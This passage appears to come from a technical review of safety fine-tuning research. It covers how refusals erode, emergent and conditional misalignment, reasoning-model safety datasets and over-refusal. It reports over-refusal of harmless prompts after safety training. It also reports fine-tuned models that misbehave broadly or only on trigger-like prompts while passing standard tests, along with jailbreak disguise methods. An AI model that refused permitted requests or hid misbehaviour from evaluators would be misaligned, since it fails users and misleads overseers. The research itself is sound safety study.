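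The 2,000 pairs were added to models that had already been through safety training, so the result is little evidence of how many pairs a base model would need. Many pairs share a request and differ only in the jailbreak around it, so they may cover far fewer than 2,000 situations. The automatic judge agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. That is about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but it makes small differences in the results hard to trust.

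### How later fine-tuning erodes refusals

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for another task, such as summarising customer chats, can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as Chen and colleagues' results also suggest. Another is that further training pulls the model back towards its pretraining, which used far more data.

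Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the original safety data affects how much a model loses. They built their own assistants from Llama 2 7B with 52,000 general examples and either no safety examples, 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700. They then fine-tuned each assistant on 52,000 Alpaca examples, with or without some of the safety data from Bianchi and colleagues mixed in at 3%. The ranges below cover different selections of the same number of safety examples:

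| Original safety examples | Unsafe rate at first | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with 3% safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 55% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 21–22% | 45–56% | 29–33% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 40–45% | 17–28% |
| About 7,700 | 3% | 32% | 22% |

The 1,000 examples had cut the unsafe rate by about two thirds, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model was little or no safer than one with no safety training. Going from 5,000 to 7,700 examples initially gained only about four points, but the gap widened to 7 to 12 points after Alpaca training. A learning curve measured straight after safety training can therefore underestimate the benefit of the later examples.

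Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied the similarity between safety data and data from a later task, expecting safety training to survive better when the two differed. They compared a model's internal state on each safety example with its internal states on the later task, then built equal-sized safety sets from the most similar examples, the least similar examples and a random selection.

The results mostly agree, but the effect is modest. With 5,000 safety examples, the unsafe rate after Alpaca was 44.7% for the most similar set and 39.7% for the least similar. The largest gap, 10.3 points, appeared when safety data was also mixed in. But with 1,000 examples, the random set did worst, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar set. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 300 prompts, which would give each score a sampling error of five or six points. Similarity probably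 helps predict the loss, but the amount of safety data made a clearer difference.

All these experiments used further SFT, while Anthropic's experiments with Claude look at whether the effects of values training last through reinforcement learning.

### Which safety examples to mix back in

Mixing safety examples into the later training helps, so a developer would want to know which ones to choose. Pham and colleagues sorted the collection from Bianchi and colleagues into four kinds by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. The "safe" collection included some needless refusals. One answer responds to a request to research Kentucky's robbery laws as if the user were planning a robbery. Examples like this may have added to the over-refusal in the original study.

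They added 50 examples of one kind at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then used only these refusals, spread evenly across categories of harm. With 150 examples, this lowered the harm score to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for randomly chosen examples. Interpolating between rows of the earlier table suggests that random choice would need about 205 examples to do as well. Careful selection therefore saved about 55 examples, which is useful if experts write each one by hand but unimportant if a language model writes them. By 500 examples the advantage had almost disappeared, with scores of 0.61 for selected examples and 0.64 for random ones.

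Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing refusals. With 100 examples, an even spread across categories scored 1.82, hardly better than 1.84 for random choice (lower is better). Also selecting for refusals lowered the score to 1.59. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues similarly found that the number of pairs mattered more than the variety of topics and jailbreaks.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data as its headline result, but the 100 examples added to 20,000 are 0.5% more data. The result also comes from a single selection that scored 1.39, and the same method scored slightly worse with 150 examples. The main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which had little safety training to forget, so the tests on models already trained as assistants are more relevant. In those tests, with 100 examples, choosing varied refusals lowered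 the score from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen 2.5.

Poor safety data can make models less safe. This happened in *DataRx* as the researchers mixed more "safe" answers from BeaverTails, a large public dataset, into training on school mathematics. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals to harmful requests from BeaverTails, and these worked better at every size than the dataset's own safe answers. But relying on refusals has the drawback described above, and over-refusal also rose in their experiments as they added more examples.

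### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset can make a model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment that is worse than weakened refusals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the original case at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples with security flaws in the answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice in a single field had the same effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

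To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features. One feature was most active on dialogue from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains, and that training on the bad examples makes it more likely to imitate the villains.

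Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, a small dataset can make a model worse in the same way that 80 good answers improved GPT-3, by selecting a way of behaving that the model has already learned.

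The damage was also quick to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. That makes 140 examples, although they report a total of 120 and their summary table gives 200. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

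The reversal was less complete than it appears from these percentages. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. They found a more serious problem: the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code.

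Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were harmful recipes, all for fish, and the rest were good recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues repaired the model with general chat, so a small set of secure code might still work better, since it corrects the original fault directly. To find out, a developer would have to test the repaired model on coding prompts as well as ordinary questions.

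## One thousand safety examples for reasoning models in STAR-1

The models in the earlier safety experiments answered requests immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, sometimes at great length. This makes it better at mathematics and programming, but it also means more can go wrong in safety training. Most of the experiments below use small, now old reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to imitate the reasoning of its large model R1.

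### Two ways safety training can fail

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance R:

safety tax = R(before safety training) − R(after safety training)

There is no tax if R stays level or rises. *Safety Tax* (2025), which named the problem, reported that training on direct refusals lowered the reasoning accuracy of two models by about 15 points.

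A likely cause is that a bare refusal teaches the model to skip its reasoning. In *R1-Act*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on bare refusals, and its average score in mathematics and coding fell from 72.6% to 55.8%. When each refusal followed a few sentences of reasoning, the score was 69.8%.

A model can also fail by recognising a harmful request and complying anyway. When In and colleagues asked reasoning models directly whether a request was harmful, the models did about as well as ordinary chat models, though the test had only 100 requests. Telling the 7B model to make this judgement before answering cut its compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 55%, without any training. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a small dataset should therefore be enough to correct this failure.

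### From 530,000 requests to 1,000 examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, tried to make reasoning models safe with 1,000 examples while keeping the tax low. They started with harmful requests from 18 existing sources and cut them down in stages:

| Stage | Examples left |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests collected | 529,816 |
| After removing near-duplicates and requests resembling test questions | 40,961 |
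| After keeping only perfect scores | 2,368 |
| After balancing sources and types of harm | 1,000 |

Between the first and second cuts to the dataset, STAR-1 turned the bare requests into full training examples. It divided harms into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and wrote a policy for each, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Under the harassment policy, for instance, the model should refuse to write an insult about a protected group but give facts and history to a user studying hate speech. If the user's purpose is unclear, the model can ask.

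GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more categories. R1 then received the request with the matching policy, reasoned about which rules applied and wrote an answer. Each example contains the request, the reasoning and the answer but leaves out the policy, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the rules unprompted. In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live so they can threaten them. R1 identifies the harassment policy, notes that it requires a refusal, considers what else to say and then gives a short refusal. OpenAI had already used this approach, known as deliberative alignment, with private data and additional reinforcement learning.

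GPT-4o scored every example from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether it used only the relevant rules and on the soundness of the reasoning. Only examples with three tens survived. To choose 1,000 of these, the researchers gave each one a discard score:

discard score = (share of examples from the same source) × (share in the same category)

The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score until 1,000 were left. They calculated each score by multiplying the shares of the remaining set that came from the example's source and belonged to its category. If the source supplied 40% of the set and the category made up 30%, the score would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Examples whose source or category had a below-average share scored zero.

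### Safety gains and reasoning losses

Supervised fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 40 update steps, which for the 8B model meant 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The table gives average results on four safety tests and five reasoning tests. The chat models are the ordinary safety-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

| Model | Safe answers: before | After STAR-1 | Chat model | Reasoning: before | After STAR-1 |
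|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 86.5% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety rose by 40 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. Some losses on individual reasoning tests were larger. The 14B model, for example, lost 5.5 points on both graduate-level science questions and programming. The reasoning averages are also noisy, because one of the five tests has only 30 questions. Two more wrong answers on that test would lower a model's average by 1.3 points, more than the reported average drop.

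When Wang, Tu and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the examples and kept only the requests and answers, the 1.5B model's safety score was 54.1% instead of 90.3%. The loss was smaller for the 7B model (14 points) and the 8B model (5 points). For ordinary chat models, examples without reasoning worked slightly better, so the best form for a safety example seems to depend on how the model normally answers.

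### The comparison with 40,000 examples

The larger rival was SafeChain, a set of 40,000 examples with reasoning. Its makers collected R1's own responses and kept the ones that a safety classifier approved. These are the shares of safe answers after training on each set:

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
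| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with middling scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Increasing the SafeChain data from 1,000 to 40,000 examples added only 3.5 to 5.2 points, while replacing the 1,000 SafeChain examples with the 1,000 in STAR-1 added 24 to 26. In and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models and found even less benefit from the extra SafeChain data. They also found that SafeChain averages 1,052 tokens per example and STAR-1 averages 359, so the larger SafeChain set contains about 42 million tokens and STAR-1 about 359,000.

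This is good evidence that the content of the examples mattered more than their number. But the two datasets differ in several ways. For example, SafeChain includes harmless requests, while STAR-1 contains only harmful ones. Some of STAR-1's advantage may therefore come from its higher proportion of refusals, which would also make over-refusal worse.

### Over-refusal and its repair

STAR-1 training made over-refusal worse in tests by In and colleagues. The original models answered at least 98% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After training, the 1.5B model answered 34%, the 7B model 67%, the 8B model 78% and the 14B model 88%. The 7B model refused to say where to buy something to "weed my garden", apparently because of the word "weed".

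STAR-1 also looked weaker against jailbreaks in these tests. The four models complied with 36% to 51% of jailbreak prompts, whereas Wang, Tu and colleagues had rated only 7% to 15% of the same models' answers to such prompts unsafe. Part of the gap must come from counting compliance rather than unsafe answers, since a model may play along with a fictional scenario without writing anything harmful.

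To reduce over-refusal, Wang, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording. For example, "How to hack a Facebook account?" becomes a question about recovering a locked account. R1 answered the new requests, and 915 examples passed a quality check. Across two models, adding these examples to the training data raised the average score for answering harmless prompts from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning improved slightly. A developer who wants this balance needs nearly 2,000 examples. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) used the combined set as its STAR-1 baseline.

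A much smaller number of harmless examples can also have a large effect. R1-Act, the dataset by In and colleagues, has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Adding the harmless requests raised the share of harmless test prompts that the 7B model answered from 22% to 70%, but also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 17%. The tradeoff was better for the 8B model, which went from answering 25% of harmless prompts to 88%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by only two percentage points.

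### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked inside reasoning models to see where a refusal gets lost. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state h and estimates the probability that it will refuse:

refusal score = σ(wᵀh + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The training data consisted of internal states from refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. The probe was more than 95% accurate on unseen examples.

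They then applied the probe to each token as the models reasoned about harmful requests. In the less safe models, the refusal score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop.

The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off the 3% that suppressed refusal most brought the rate of successful attacks below 10%, which is evidence that these heads help cause the failure. It is less clear that the model "intended" to refuse beforehand. In the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every normal answer followed a harmless one, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning may only mean that the model has detected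 a harmful subject.

Either way, the drop can be used to choose training examples. For each request in a pool, the researchers took the score on the plateau, I, and the score at the end, I′:

misalignment score = I − I′

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the request gets 0.7. If it falls only to 0.85, the request gets 0.05 and is probably of little use, because the model was already about to refuse. The method keeps the requests with the largest drops.

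The pool was a set of 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of direct harmful requests and jailbreaks. The table shows the rate of successful attacks on two DeepSeek models after training on the whole pool or on a selection:

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
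| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| Largest refusal drops | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues describe the models trained on 700 examples as comparable in safety to those trained on the whole pool. The 700 examples do achieve most of the improvement, but averaged over the four results, attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time after training on 700 examples and 1.6% after training on 40,000. For a widely used model, that threefold difference in failures could easily justify the longer training.

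The paper also says that the other two methods "require" 21,566 and 5,616 examples, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The two filters selected that many examples, and nobody cut either selection down to 700 to see whether it would still work.

Training on the 700 examples lowered scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the whole pool. But each model went through its data once, four examples at a time, so the small set gave 175 updates and the large one 10,000. With so few updates, any 700 examples might have done as little damage. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

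### The missing random subset

Neither study compared its selection with an equally large random sample from the same pool. STAR-1's random 1,000 examples came from SafeChain, so that comparison shows that STAR-1 has better content than SafeChain, but not that the scoring helped. Neither the original paper nor the conference version, *STAR-1* (2026), reports a model trained on all 41,000 examples. The middling set can't replace a random sample, because the researchers deliberately chose examples with an average score of 7.7. If typical examples in the pool scored higher, a random 1,000 would probably have done better. The refusal cliff results include no random sample of 700 examples.

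R1-Act gives a hint of how a random subset might have performed. It drew its harmful requests at random from SafeChain and added a one-sentence judgement of harm to each. All four models complied with harmful requests less often after this training than after STAR-1, by 8 to 13 points on three models and 5 on the fourth. The training settings differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the form of the reasoning may matter more than the choice of requests.

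### Data collected and data trained on

"One thousand examples" is the amount of data that STAR-1 trains on. The amount collected was about 41,000. If N is the number of examples collected and n the number used for training, the total cost is roughly:

cost = N × (cost of producing and scoring one example) + n × (cost of training on one example)

Selection reduces the number of training examples but not the number of candidates that must be processed first. For STAR-1, R1 had to write about 41,000 answers with reasoning, and GPT-4o had to score them. The refusal-cliff method can rank its 40,000 requests only after the target model has reasoned through all of them. A different model may fail on different requests, so a developer would probably have to repeat the ranking for each model.

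The effort of building the pool matters little when someone else has already published one, as Wang, Tu and colleagues did. But a method that discards 40 examples for every one it keeps saves almost no work for experts who write examples by hand, so PALMS and LIMA are more useful precedents for them.

The discarded requests can also be useful for training other models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, drew 10,000 requests from the pool of 41,000 to train models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They had a smaller reasoning model write new answers because, in their tests, small models learned less from the most powerful teachers.

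## 2,400 examples against 262,000 in the Less is Safer study

Li and colleagues built Less is Safer (LIS), a dataset of 1,200 harmful requests with safe answers and 1,200 harmless requests that sound harmful, with helpful answers. On two model families, it balanced safety and over-refusal better than datasets of about 19,000, 26,000 and 262,000 examples. The study also included random samples, which the STAR-1 and refusal-cliff studies lacked. These samples suggest that the harmless half of the dataset contributed more to the result than the selection method did.

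### What the large datasets contain

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) created two of the comparison datasets in *TRIDENT*. They used a language model with its safety training removed to invent characters, such as a manipulative hacker, and write harmful requests those characters might make. GPT-4o mini wrote the safe answers. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. For TRIDENT-Edge, which has 18,773, they disguised the requests with six jailbreak methods, such as hiding them in computer code or translating them into a less common language. Neither dataset includes harmless requests.

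Wu and colleagues didn't show that this many examples are needed, because their main comparison cut every dataset to 3,000. Variety mattered at that size. Averaged over seven tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time after training on 3,000 TRIDENT-Core examples, and 19% of the time when the 3,000 had repetitive or simplified wording.

The largest comparison dataset is WildJailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built it by collecting jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and having language models apply them to new requests. The dataset has four parts: about 50,000 direct harmful requests, 50,000 harmless requests that resemble them, 83,000 jailbreaks and 79,000 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The harmless parts reduce unnecessary refusals. A Llama 2 model trained only on the harmful parts refused 54% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared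 with 1.6% for one trained on all four.

### Choosing prompts by their features

A language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, which are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one, almost all zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. The entries in the longer list are called features. Because so few are active (nonzero) at once, many of them match something recognisable, such as biological weapons or question marks. Li and colleagues used a public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features, about 50 of which are active at each token.

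They counted a feature as present in a prompt if it was active at any token. For each feature they then compared p_safe, the share of prompts in the safety dataset that contain it, with p_gen, the share in Alpaca's ordinary instructions:

score = log[p_safe / (1 − p_safe)] − log[p_gen / (1 − p_gen)]

A tiny added constant keeps the score finite when a share is zero. The logarithms let rare features count. Suppose that one feature appears in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and another in 50% and 48%. Both gaps are about two percentage points, but the scores are very different:

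Rare feature: log(0.02 / 0.98) − log(0.001 / 0.999) = 3.01

Common feature: log(0.50 / 0.50) − log(0.48 / 0.52) = 0.08

Any feature with a score above zero counts as safety-related, which is a loose test. Of the 77,291 features that TRIDENT-Edge activates, 54,390 pass, and the 50 highest-scoring ones include features for pedicures and music-industry events. A language model given descriptions of nearly all the features classified only 11,470 as related to safety.

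The next step is to pick prompts that cover as many of these features as possible. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best prompt available at each step without planning ahead:

value of a prompt = safety features not yet covered / number of words

After each choice it recalculates the values, since the chosen prompt's features are no longer new. Dividing by length stops it from filling the dataset with long jailbreaks. One of its early choices was a 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud through legal loopholes. A 212-word request to justify violent protests ranked last because most of it was harmless background. The 1,200 harmful requests selected this way cover 91.7% of the features the language model had marked, compared with 70.8% for a random 1,200.

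### Writing harmless requests that sound harmful

For the other half of LIS, Li and colleagues used the same algorithm to pick 1,200 harmless requests from OR-Bench, then made them harder with four model roles:

1. A generator rewrites the request to make it sound riskier.
2. A guard, which is a safety classifier, checks the new version. If the guard sees no risk, the generator tries again.
3. A judge decides whether a version that alarmed the guard is really harmful. If it is, the generator tones it down.
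4. A writer answers the harmless part of the accepted request and declines or warns about the rest.

One request began as a question about artistically camouflaging skin imperfections. The judge rejected a version about hiding fresh marks from a teacher who might report self-harm. It accepted the fifth attempt, a question about covering scratches from a broken bracelet to avoid a false alarm. The answer explains which concealer to use, then mentions a crisis line in case the marks are not accidental.

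A professional reviewer checked 200 of these requests and approved 91%, so roughly 100 of the 1,200 may be either truly harmful or too obviously harmless. The trained model carried the style of the answers over to other prompts. About 65% of the training answers end with a sentence like "I hope this helps", and the model ended 20% of its safe replies to one set of jailbreaks the same way. A model trained only on the harmful half never did. Learning to split a harmless request into safe and risky parts may therefore have changed how the model handles harmful ones.

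General examples can't always replace targeted ones like these. After Menezes and colleagues restored the share of ordinary data in their Portuguese training mix, the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples about such crises fixed this.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

Li and colleagues trained two models that had no safety training: Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT on Alpaca, and the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. Every dataset got the same training settings. The table averages six unsafe rates and five over-refusal rates for each model:

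| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Over-refusal | F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.32 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.09 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 64.34 | 5.1% | 35.4% | 76.91 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 66.96 | 2.8% | 40.3% | 73.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 67.84 | 4.2% | 35.3% | 77.25 |
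| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 65.48 | 3.9% | 37.4% | 75.83 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.46 | 10.2% | 33.2% | 76.63 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.38 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.67 |

In this F1 score, recall is 100 minus the average unsafe rate and precision is 100 minus average over-refusal. For LIS on Llama:

Recall: 100 − 4.38 = 95.62

Precision: 100 − 27.73 = 72.27

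F1: 2 × 95.62 × 72.27 / (95.62 + 72.27) = 82.32

LIS has the highest F1 on both models. It scored higher than the full TRIDENT sets because models trained on it refused far fewer harmless requests, but those models also gave 1.7 to 3.5 times as many unsafe answers. A developer whose main concern is dangerous answers might reasonably choose TRIDENT.

Training on LIS took 0.99 GPU-hours, against 11.5 for TRIDENT-Core and 289.2 for WildJailbreak. These figures overstate how much compute the smaller dataset saves, because those for the two larger datasets come from their original training recipes. TRIDENT's goes through the data seven times, and WildJailbreak's adds a large general dataset. The LIS figure also leaves out the earlier training on Alpaca. Choosing the prompts took little compute, since scoring about 100,000 candidates at 10.7 milliseconds each would take one GPU roughly 18 minutes.

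### What the random samples show

Using all of TRIDENT instead of a random 2,400 examples changed F1 by less than three points, and lowered it in three of the four comparisons. By this measure, the extra examples in both sets mostly repeat what the model has already learned. But the rest of TRIDENT-Edge did cut Qwen's unsafe rate from 5.1% to 2.8%, while increasing over-refusal.

Adding more WildJailbreak data kept improving the models. On Llama, going from 2,400 random examples to all 262,000 raised F1 from 71.46 to 79.38 and lowered both kinds of error. On Qwen, F1 rose by three points, almost entirely because the model over-refused less. *WildTeaming at Scale* also found that more data kept helping. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to general training data made a Llama 2 model much safer, but getting more than 95% satisfactory responses took up to 60,000. In a larger experiment, going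 from 20,000 examples to 200,000 lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 4.3% to 1.7%. The test jailbreaks came from the same source as the training data, so the gain on unfamiliar attacks might differ.

The random WildJailbreak sample is also a useful control because it has nearly the same size as LIS and a similar share of harmless examples, about half. Both models still scored more than ten points higher with LIS. Including harmless examples is therefore not enough, and their content must matter too. It is hard to say which part of the content matters, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildJailbreak and a much newer model wrote those in the harmless half of LIS.

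The comparison with the full WildJailbreak set is closer than it looks from the averages. Much of LIS's low over-refusal comes from one test, FalseReject, where the Llama model trained on LIS refused 11% of harmless requests and the one trained on WildJailbreak refused 49%. Li and colleagues also drew on FalseReject when writing their harmless requests, and the test's judge accepts answers that help with only part of a request, which models trained on LIS often give. On XSTest, the LIS model refused more, 35% against 6%. Without FalseReject, WildJailbreak would have the higher F1 on Llama, 82.4 to 79.5, but LIS would still lead on Qwen, 86.1 to 83.8.

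The shared training settings may also favour LIS. Li and colleagues tuned them on a dataset the size of LIS, which gets about 150 updates, and then used them for WildJailbreak, which gets more than 16,000. A developer with 262,000 examples would look for settings that suit a dataset of that size.

### How much the selection adds

The best evidence for the feature-based selection is a separate experiment with 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core. These are the average unsafe rates on Llama:

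| How the 1,200 examples were chosen | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Fewest safety features | 13.2% |
| At random | 13.1% |
| Clusters of similar prompts | 12.2% |
| Most new features | 10.9% |
| Most new features per word | 8.9% |

Selecting the examples cut unsafe answers by about a third compared with choosing them at random. But this experiment used a learning rate ten times lower than the main one, which Li and colleagues chose partly because it made differences between datasets clear. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal.

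With the main settings, the advantage disappears. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 harmful requests chosen by features, without the harmless half, the unsafe rate was 2.1% and over-refusal was 56.5%, compared with 2.3% and 52.0% for a random 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge. So the algorithm probably helps when training is light, but it can't explain much of the main result. Settling this would require training on 1,200 random harmful requests combined with the harmless half of LIS.

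Training on 2,400 harmless examples alone gave the opposite result. The model had an over-refusal rate of 18.1% but gave unsafe answers to 27.4% of harmful requests. Its F1 of 76.96 is still higher than that of any Llama model trained on a TRIDENT set, although those models gave unsafe answers only about 2% or 3% of the time.

Li and colleagues also rebuilt LIS twice, using other ways of identifying safety features. The version based on features that a language model had marked scored an F1 of 74.41 on Llama and 85.88 on Qwen. The version based on an autoencoder given extra training on safety text scored 79.39 and 87.97, even though it shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with the original. On Qwen, all three versions scored at least six points higher than the full WildJailbreak set. On Llama, one scored lower, one tied and one scored three points higher, so the case for the compact dataset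 is much stronger on Qwen.

### Where the improvement levels off

Li and colleagues settled on 1,200 harmful requests after trying several sizes on Llama:

| Harmful requests | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Less is Safer then added harmless requests to a set of 1,200 harmful ones. Adding 600 reduced over-refusal to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 reduced it to 1.4%. The unsafe rate rose slightly, to 1.1%.

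The curve looks flat after about 1,000 harmful requests. On 2,000 harmful test prompts, the models trained on 1,200 and 1,800 examples differed by three unsafe answers. But those prompts came from the same sources as the training data. In one of the outside tests, the finished LIS model gave unsafe answers to 12.5% of the jailbreaks, so it still had a lot of room for improvement. More varied examples could have lowered that rate, even if more TRIDENT examples might not have.

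A model that has already had safety training may need far less data. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports strong safety results from 100 training examples. The method creates a safer teacher by pushing the model's internal state towards refusal, then trains the model to copy the teacher only at the tokens that matter for safety. This works only if the model can already refuse, so the result doesn't apply to a base model.

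The idea that alignment levels off early goes back at least to 2024, when Khera and colleagues reported their exponential plateau. They trained Mistral 7B with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with the reference answers in each dataset. The table shows how often it preferred the model's:

| Dataset | Examples | Before | 10% of data | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
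|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 85,074 | 18.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 28,334 | 8.4% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 21.7% | 24.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 122,270 | 7.6% | 17.1% | 23.7% | 24.0% | 27.5% | 26.9% |

With Anthropic's data, the first tenth produced 94% of the final gain. With OpenAssistant, the model was still improving at the end. Khera and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off to all three datasets, but each curve's ceiling is the highest win rate they measured. The fits therefore assume a ceiling and can't show that one exists, which is a serious problem for OpenAssistant.

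Less is Safer also selected small subsets for their variety and quality. About 3,000 of Anthropic's examples did better than the full set, with a win rate of 84.9%. A selected tenth of OpenAssistant fell 2.9 points short of the full dataset, and a selected tenth of UltraFeedback fell 1.6 points short. All three selections beat the win rates given for random samples, but those rates are identical to those of the full training runs at the 10% mark, so there may have been no separate runs on random data.

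### Cleaner pairs in a better order

Preference datasets can also be made smaller by removing pairs that teach the wrong lesson, and there can be many of these. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked 92,840 pairs from two popular datasets. In one, 82% of the answers marked as better were unsafe, because the label only meant "safer than the other". In the other, 87% of the answers marked as worse were safe, including a refusal to give out a senator's home address. Only 10,931 pairs had a safe answer marked as better and an unsafe one marked as worse.

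The cleaned pairs worked much better than a larger set built from BeaverTails, a public collection of more than 300,000 answers labelled for safety. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The model gave harmful answers to 24% of unfamiliar harmful requests after training on about 8,700 cleaned pairs, and to 72% after training on 36,000 BeaverTails pairs. The BeaverTails pairs were probably noisier, and they also covered few situations for their number, since the whole set of 45,000 pairs shared only 4,617 prompts.

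The main aim of the study was to test a curriculum, an order of training from easy to hard. The model first answers each prompt itself. If its answer is more similar to the safe answer than to the unsafe one, the pair counts as easy:

margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

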